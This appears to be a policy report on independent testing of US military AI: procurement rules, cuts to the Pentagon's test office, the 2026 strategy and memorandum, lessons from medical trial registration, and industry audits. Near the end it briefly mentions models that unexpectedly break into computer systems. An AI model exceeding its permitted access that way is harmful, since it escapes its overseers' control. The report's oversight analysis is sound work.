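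Internal guidance doesn't always change what programmes do. Pentagon officials say the AI projects and weapons the department is building do not always closely follow its guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). That finding, from GAO's October review, concerned the responsible-AI guidelines, not the testing manual.

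### Do these rules reach AI?

How the Pentagon buys a product can matter as much as what the product does. Here is how the rules would probably apply to three purchases:

| Rule | Chatbot under an other transaction agreement | Targeting platform bought as a commercial product | Drone on a rapid acquisition path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's staff may not help conduct the operational test | Does not apply | Applies only if the platform is a major weapon programme | Does not apply |
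| Maker may not set the operational test's criteria | Doubtful | Arguable, if there is such a test | Probably applies, if there is such a test |
| Rules on organizational conflicts of interest | Apply only if the agreement includes them | Apply | Apply to an ordinary contract, but not automatically to an other transaction agreement |
| Advisory committee law | Does not cover advice given under the agreement | Does not cover advice given under the contract | Does not cover advice given under the contract |
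| Manual on testing AI | Matters only if the military runs an operational test | The same | The same |

These rules are weakest for the chatbot. An other transaction agreement is not a procurement contract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not automatically apply. The ban on setting criteria covers companies that developed a system for the military or one of its contractors, and an AI laboratory could argue that the ban doesn't cover it because it developed its model for the public. That argument would be weaker for a version the laboratory had adapted to classified networks.

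The agreement can also define what counts as a successful prototype, in terms that the company helped negotiate. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the company competitively, the law allows a follow-on production deal without another competition. Officials could negotiate stricter terms than the regulation requires, such as a held-out test and full access to the logs. But they don't have to, and a large AI laboratory with many other customers may refuse.

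The conflict-of-interest rules cover the targeting platform, but they were designed mainly for companies that advise, evaluate or write specifications. They do little to restrict a company that only sells its own software. Under the traditional rules for commercial products, buyers also generally rely on the seller's quality checks instead of government inspection before delivery. This works for spreadsheets but is risky for targeting software, which has few other customers.

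Even if the platform counted as a major weapon programme, the combat-support exception could let the company's engineers take part in the test. Companies such as Palantir place engineers beside troops, and a realistic test may need them there. But an engineer who fixes a fault within an hour during the trial might have to support ten units at once in wartime. The test would then make the product look better than it is, even though the engineer's presence was lawful. Testers could limit the problem by allowing only as many engineers as a unit would have in wartime.

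The drone's route is called the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for producing prototypes or fielding equipment within about five years. Programmes on this path do not legally count as major ones, even when they are expensive. The operational test office can add them to its oversight list. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

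The other 95 or so efforts may still have been tested well, because the services' own agencies can test systems that are not on the list. The 110 also include weapons without AI. Staff at the test office told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but GAO's published summary does not name a programme that did so.

### The cuts to the operational test office

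On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to end any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The Pentagon said this would return the office to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and give the military services more power, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Hegseth predicted in his memorandum that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

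There is a reasonable argument for the changes, since the services already have their own test agencies and having a second group of officials check their work adds expense and delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and some were overseeing weapons they lacked the expertise to judge. Staff told GAO that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

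Published staff counts differ:

| Source | What it counts | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in GAO's report, added up | Authorised civilian posts in each part of the office | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 |
| Letter from members of Congress, citing another page of GAO's report | Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Breaking Defense | Civilian posts cut | Not given | Nearly 100 fewer |

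The figures in the letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) are consistent, because a cut from 126 posts to 30 removes 96. GAO must have left some of the 126 posts out of its table, but it does not explain which. All these figures are for civilians, and the office also has military staff.

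The table also shows a partial recovery that the letter leaves out. By January 2026 the office's cyber team had recovered to 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land weapons team had only 5 of its original 19. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the job cuts can't explain all of it.

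The office also lost access to test data for about two months, because the cuts stopped work on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that manages the data. The institute does not sell weapons, but the Pentagon still depended on it because it had no database of its own. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build one.

The law requires the military services to give the test office access to their records and admit its observers to tests when it asks, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. These powers are strong, but the office needs people to read the records and attend the tests.

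The members of Congress who signed the August 2026 letter want the cuts reversed. They also objected that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Those public reports had described, for example, the problems with the F-35 simulator. In one of the letter's 26 questions, the members asked whether defence companies had helped decide which programmes came off the oversight list, though the letter contains no evidence that they had.

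### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gives the clearest official case for moving faster. Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In this view, AI models improve so quickly that a careful force would always be fighting with old ones. The Department of War listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

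The strategy sets a goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing vendors, so a company that spends two months on extra military tests could lose business to one that does not. Thirty days may be plenty for an automated benchmark, which can put thousands of questions to a chatbot overnight, but it is much less likely to be enough for a trial in which ordinary troops use the model under pressure.

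The other tool is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. It can't waive statutes such as section 4171, but it appears to be able to waive requirements in the AI testing manual. When the test office's director waives the ban on conflicted advisers, the inspector general has to review the decision. The strategy doesn't require a similar review of the board's waivers or require the board to publish them.

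The strategy also sets a new evaluation norm by ordering CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on those measures. This could end spending on products that nobody wants. But heavy use is weak evidence of quality, so the value of the measures depends largely on whether CDAO counts mistakes when it assesses a system's effect on missions, and on who supplies the data. If the figures come from the seller's own logs, the seller is again providing the evidence about its product.

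The push continued in November 2026, when Hegseth issued guidance to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding weapons that stop drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Few people would defend a long wait for equipment that protects soldiers from drone attacks. Its makers would also welcome quicker approval, so it is hard to separate military need from commercial interest.

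### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. It calls for deep partnerships with industry, but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems.

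The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect troops from losing a system they need. If agencies enforce it, the rule would also protect the value of test results, because a seller could not quietly replace a model after it had passed a test.

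With limited exceptions, another provision requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In principle this could punish a company that keeps supplying unreliable AI, but it could equally deter one from insisting that its model is unfit for some military use, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. White House officials review the methods, which become public only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not know whether they exist. The memorandum does not restrict the drafting to government staff or define what part companies may play in it. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

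The other document is a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. The directive covers the testing and use of such weapons, and requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before fielding. The new version was due by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December.

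A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The delay could mean that officials are taking such concerns seriously, or only that they are late.

Definitions will matter as much as procedures. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the problem as disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. If the new directive defined them narrowly, the makers of many AI systems would escape its reviews. For example, the video tool only recommends targets, so its maker would prefer a definition limited to weapons that fire by themselves.

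EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, however, expects in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum's four pillars, including assurance, will become contract requirements for companies. The wording of those contracts would show how much testing the government wants.

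### What Congress has done

Congress has pushed back mildly on the cuts. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the test office to carry out its legal duties, including money for outside research centres. But the Secretary decides how much is enough, and the section did not restore the lost posts. By May 2026, the Pentagon had still not justified the reorganisation or delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress had ordered, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

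The same act ordered the department-wide framework for assessing major AI systems. That framework could cover the chatbot and the targeting platform, which mostly fall outside section 4171. But the Pentagon will write the framework, and the law does not require it to include a similar ban on sellers setting the criteria.

In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations to improve them. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

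GAO made no formal recommendations in its June 2026 report on the test office, but it suggested that lawmakers consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Such a duty would help more with the drone than with the chatbot, which may never become a formal weapon programme.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the provisions become law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

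## What would make the evaluation of military AI independent?

Keeping the seller out of a test does not make the test independent. The Army ran the first Bradley tests itself and still chose lenient conditions. An evaluator may be free of the seller but depend on the buyer, or may control the scoring but have no means of examining the software. It helps to break independence into six questions, shown here with the imaginary video tool:

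- Who pays? If the tool's maker hires the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to keep the maker happy.
- Who picks the criterion? Somebody has to decide whether missing a tank is worse than flagging a tractor.
- Who holds the test data? A maker that has the footage can tune the tool to it.
- Who has access to the system? An evaluator who can only send in video and read the results may not notice that the maker changed the model last week.
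- Who may publish? A bad result does little good if only the programme manager reads it.
- Who can stop fielding? The evaluator may report that the tool fails in snow, and the Army may send it to Norway anyway.

### Who could do the evaluating?

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly judge military AI. None of them can stop the military from fielding a system, and they differ on the other five questions roughly as follows:

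| Evaluator | Who pays | Who picks the criterion | Who holds the test data | Access to the system | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military test agencies | The service that wants the system | The service, through its requirement | The agency | Good for equipment the service owns; for commercial AI, it depends on the contract | The service and the Pentagon, which classify many reports |
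| Government-linked research centres | The office that orders the study | Usually that office | That office or the centre | Whatever the office can provide | The centre, usually with the office's consent |
| The government's civilian AI evaluators | Congress, through the Commerce Department | The evaluators, sometimes with partners | The evaluators | Public models, and unreleased ones if the company agrees | The evaluators, within limits the administration sets |
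| Commercial auditors | Usually the company under audit | The company and the auditor, by contract | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company |
| Universities | Governments, foundations and companies | The researchers, within the terms of the grant | The researchers | Mostly public versions | The researchers, unless a contract or secrecy prevents it |

The military's own test agencies have troops, test ranges and security clearances that others can't easily match. But their commanders belong to the same service as the officers who want the weapon. The operational test office partly corrects for this by reporting to Congress, but the defence secretary can cut its staff.

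The Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE are non-profit organisations that run federally funded research centres. These centres generally may not compete with companies for government work, so they have no product to favour. But they depend on the offices that order their studies. When the Pentagon shrank the operational test office, the institute's work on test data stopped. MITRE's engineers also help agencies design systems, so an agency could ask them to assess one they had helped design.

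The civilian evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the centre assess early versions of their models before release. Under President Biden, the government had made similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes as voluntary. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model may hesitate to publish a verdict that would lead the company to withhold the next one.

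The White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced AI models before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, so some of the firms whose models it covers know criteria that are hidden from the public.

The administration is moving the evaluation of national security AI away from NIST. Nguyen and Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the National Security Agency and the Pentagon respectively, explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 memorandum brings testing inside the military and intelligence agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts. The agencies are to build their own capacity for independent evaluation, including a test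 range. That could make them much less dependent on sellers, but they would still be judging their own purchases.

Commercial auditors can recruit specialists faster than the government can, and they see the products of many companies. But a client who dislikes their findings can hire another auditor the next year.

A professor with tenure can criticise a weapons programme and keep their job, as Theodore Postol did over missile defence. But Postol's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a research laboratory for the Pentagon and is working with Saab on DARPA's attempt to measure ethical behaviour. Many academics also lack the security clearances needed to see military systems.

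Since these evaluators depend on different people, an army could divide the work among them. For the video tool, a research centre might hold the footage and decide which flights to exclude, the Army's test agency might fly the missions, and the operational test office might report to Congress. The maker's engineers would explain the tool's known faults before anyone wrote the test plan. Anyone who wanted to bias the test would have to influence several organisations. But the arrangement would take longer to set up, and the organisations might blame one another if the test ran late.

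### What happened when medicine made researchers commit in advance

Medical researchers have tried to reduce bias without removing companies from trials, mainly by entering each trial in a public register before it starts and stating what they will measure.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 percent), but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8 percent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

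A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the state of the arteries. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they can choose whichever improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one, so if the researchers had been free to switch, nearly half might have reported success, not far from the earlier rate.

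Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for the fall. Researchers had not switched to tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. Companies had not withdrawn either, since 23 of the 25 later trials received company money or donated drugs. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the heart institute had become more directly involved in running the trials. They therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall.

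Other comparisons show a similar but weaker pattern. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, gathered 322 trials from many fields of medicine. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show effects about a fifth larger on the measure used, but the margin of error just included no difference.

*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found a much wider gap in trials of exercise after knee replacement. Trials registered in advance showed practically no benefit, with an average effect of 0.06 on a scale where 0.5 is usually called moderate, compared with 0.67 for trials registered late and 0.59 for unregistered ones. The trials registered in advance were also generally better designed, so registration may partly be a sign of careful researchers. *Association of trial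 registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) found that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the drug.

Registration seems to help, but nobody knows by how much, and researchers can easily evade it by registering late. Of the 225 registered trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample, researchers registered 142 after the trial had begun, and 54 of those after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome. Late registration was still common in recent trials on gut and liver diseases. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that researchers had registered 312 of 362 such trials, a fifth of them late.

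A register also does little good if the results are never published. Most registered cancer trials were still unpublished when Rasmussen and colleagues wrote. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results in the public register, usually within a year of finishing.

A 2010 law made drug companies report what they pay doctors, but disclosing these ties doesn't remove them. Only one of the 30 older heart trials had reported its researchers' financial links to companies. Every later paper with a disclosure section listed at least one author with such a link, yet hardly any of those trials favoured the treatment. This suggests that company ties do less harm when researchers have to name the main outcome in advance and a public body oversees the trial.

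### The same remedies on a test range

Military planners could file their criteria with an office outside the programme before the first test run. The filing would include the measure, the pass mark, the conditions, the number of runs, the rule for excluding a run and the software version. The operational test office already approves test plans for the weapons on its oversight list, so the change would matter most for prototypes, software subscriptions and tests that companies run themselves. Experience in medicine shows why the date matters, and a filing made after the first run should not count.

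Suppose the video tool is no better than what the Army already has, and testers compare the two on ten unrelated measures. If each measure has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. To guard against this, the planners would have to say beforehand which measures the tool must pass. Filing all ten in advance would not help if the maker could still claim success on any of them. The planners could still change the plan for a good reason, such as a new enemy jammer, if they recorded the date and the reason.

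The government should also hold the test data. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a central collection of benchmarks under CDAO. Bidders would have to take part in tests before the Pentagon awards a contract, and the Pentagon's own staff would attack each model as an enemy might. A central collection would let offices reuse each other's work, but a single leak could spoil many tests. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by sharing the measures and past scores widely while letting only a few people see the questions.

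Chatbots are harder to test independently because testers usually have to send their questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them. Testers could put secret questions to the models that eight companies are deploying on the Pentagon's classified networks, provided the contracts bar the companies' engineers from reading the questions.

Medical trials also have an equivalent of the log of excluded runs, a diagram that accounts for every patient from recruitment to the final analysis. Of the 30 older heart trials, 5 included one, compared with 14 of the 25 later ones. A similar diagram for the video tool might show 60 flights planned, 52 flown, 6 excluded because the video link dropped, and 46 scored. Whoever decides whether to exclude a flight should not know whether the tool found its target.

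Barring firms from selling the kinds of AI products they evaluate would be the most disruptive change. Financial auditing has had a similar rule since 2002, when American law forbade accounting firms to sell many other services to the listed companies they audit. The Pentagon could bar any firm that writes the criteria for a type of AI product, or scores it, from selling such products or working for a bidder for three years. Scale AI would then have to choose between testing models for the Pentagon and selling it AI. Some of the best-qualified firms would choose to sell because those contracts are larger, so the Pentagon would have to pay enough for independent testing to be a viable business.

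Disclosure would be easier to introduce. Anyone who drafts a manual or scores a test could list what they earn from companies with an interest in it. This would not have stopped MPRI from writing the Army's manual on contractors, but readers would have known that a contractor wrote it.

Congress could receive the full classified report on each important test, and the public could receive a short summary. The summary would list who wrote the criteria, when they filed them, how many runs were planned and how many were excluded, and, where safe, the verdict. Even a secret register of tests would help. If the FDA had not kept a file on every trial, researchers could not have shown how many failed antidepressant trials were missing from the journals.

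None of this would let an evaluator stop a bad system. Testers are not well placed to hold a veto, since a flawed tool may still be better than nothing for troops already under attack. A milder rule would require any official who fields a system after a failed test to explain the decision to Congress in writing. This would fit the June 2026 memorandum, which makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how the military uses AI.

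### Cost, delay and secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists warns that running benchmarks on advanced models can cost millions of dollars. Whether independent testing is worth that much depends on the price of the system. A $2 million test of a $100 million system is worth the money if it has more than a one-in-fifty chance of preventing a useless purchase, even without counting any lives it saves. The same test would make no financial sense for a $500,000 subscription, and officials would do better to reuse an existing test.

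Delay is a stronger objection, particularly in wartime. Filing criteria should take only hours or days, because somebody has to choose them anyway. Collecting and labelling secret test footage may take months. But the footage depends on the task, not the model, so the Army could prepare it before a new model comes out and then run the test well within the Pentagon's 30-day limit. If a unit needs the tool before a trial with troops can finish, officials could grant a waiver that expires after, say, 90 days unless the results have arrived.

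Skipping tests may also save less time than its supporters hope. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even with the Barrier Removal Board in place. They do not say why, so the delay may have had nothing to do with testing.

The military has good reason to keep some results secret. If the Army announced that its tool misses 40 percent of vehicles in snow, an enemy would know when to attack. An enemy would gain much less from knowing how many flights were excluded or which firm drafted the pass mark. Government testers can sign an agreement to protect a company's trade secrets. The military could prepare unclassified versions of some tests, for example with video from a training exercise, so that academics without clearances can take part.

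### NIST's evaluation platform

NIST's civilian platform for testing models on non-public data, which opened in July 2026, already separates several of the roles. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), an organisation gives NIST a task, along with data that nobody else has seen. NIST runs the models that developers volunteer, then publishes each model's name and score, with the margin of uncertainty.

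The developer therefore neither holds the data nor does the scoring, and it cannot keep a poor result private by leaving it out of its own announcement. But a developer that expects to do badly can decline to take part. The organisation that supplies the data also chooses the task, and anyone who accepts the rules can take part. If a company supplied images that suited its own products, the scores could mislead even if NIST calculated them correctly, so readers need to know who provided the data.

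The platform is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. The first tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genetic data and events in video, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. NIST cautions that a model may perform differently on new data, and says a score is not an endorsement.

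Neither document mentions military use. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Army could probably submit unclassified drone video and learn how several models handle it. NIST publishes the scores, so the Army would have to choose footage whose results it did not mind an enemy seeing. For classified footage, the Pentagon would need a similar platform on its own networks.

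### The auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise comes from an accord that their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
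- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them

The accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for auditors to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower than assessing whether the AI is safe. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned. The companies selling the AI will pay the auditors, and they will also help write the criteria, because they have agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

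The timetable is odd too. Under the deadlines the White House published on 3 December, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditors who will check them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges are voluntary, and the accord creates no new legal requirements.

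Companies also pay their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But the law requires listed companies to have them, public accounting rules set out what auditors must check, and a regulator inspects the large audit firms. AI auditors have no comparable system yet. Reports to independent board members are a safeguard because those members could learn of a problem that managers would prefer to hide. However, board members owe their duties to the company, not to the soldiers who use its products.

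The four layers cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that unexpectedly break into computer systems, but they do not mention military use. The military would benefit from controls on such break-ins, since a model that enters the wrong network is dangerous in any headquarters. But an auditor could approve all the controls without checking whether the model ranks targets correctly, and would need security clearances to examine its use on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, so the Pentagon could ask for audits of military versions.
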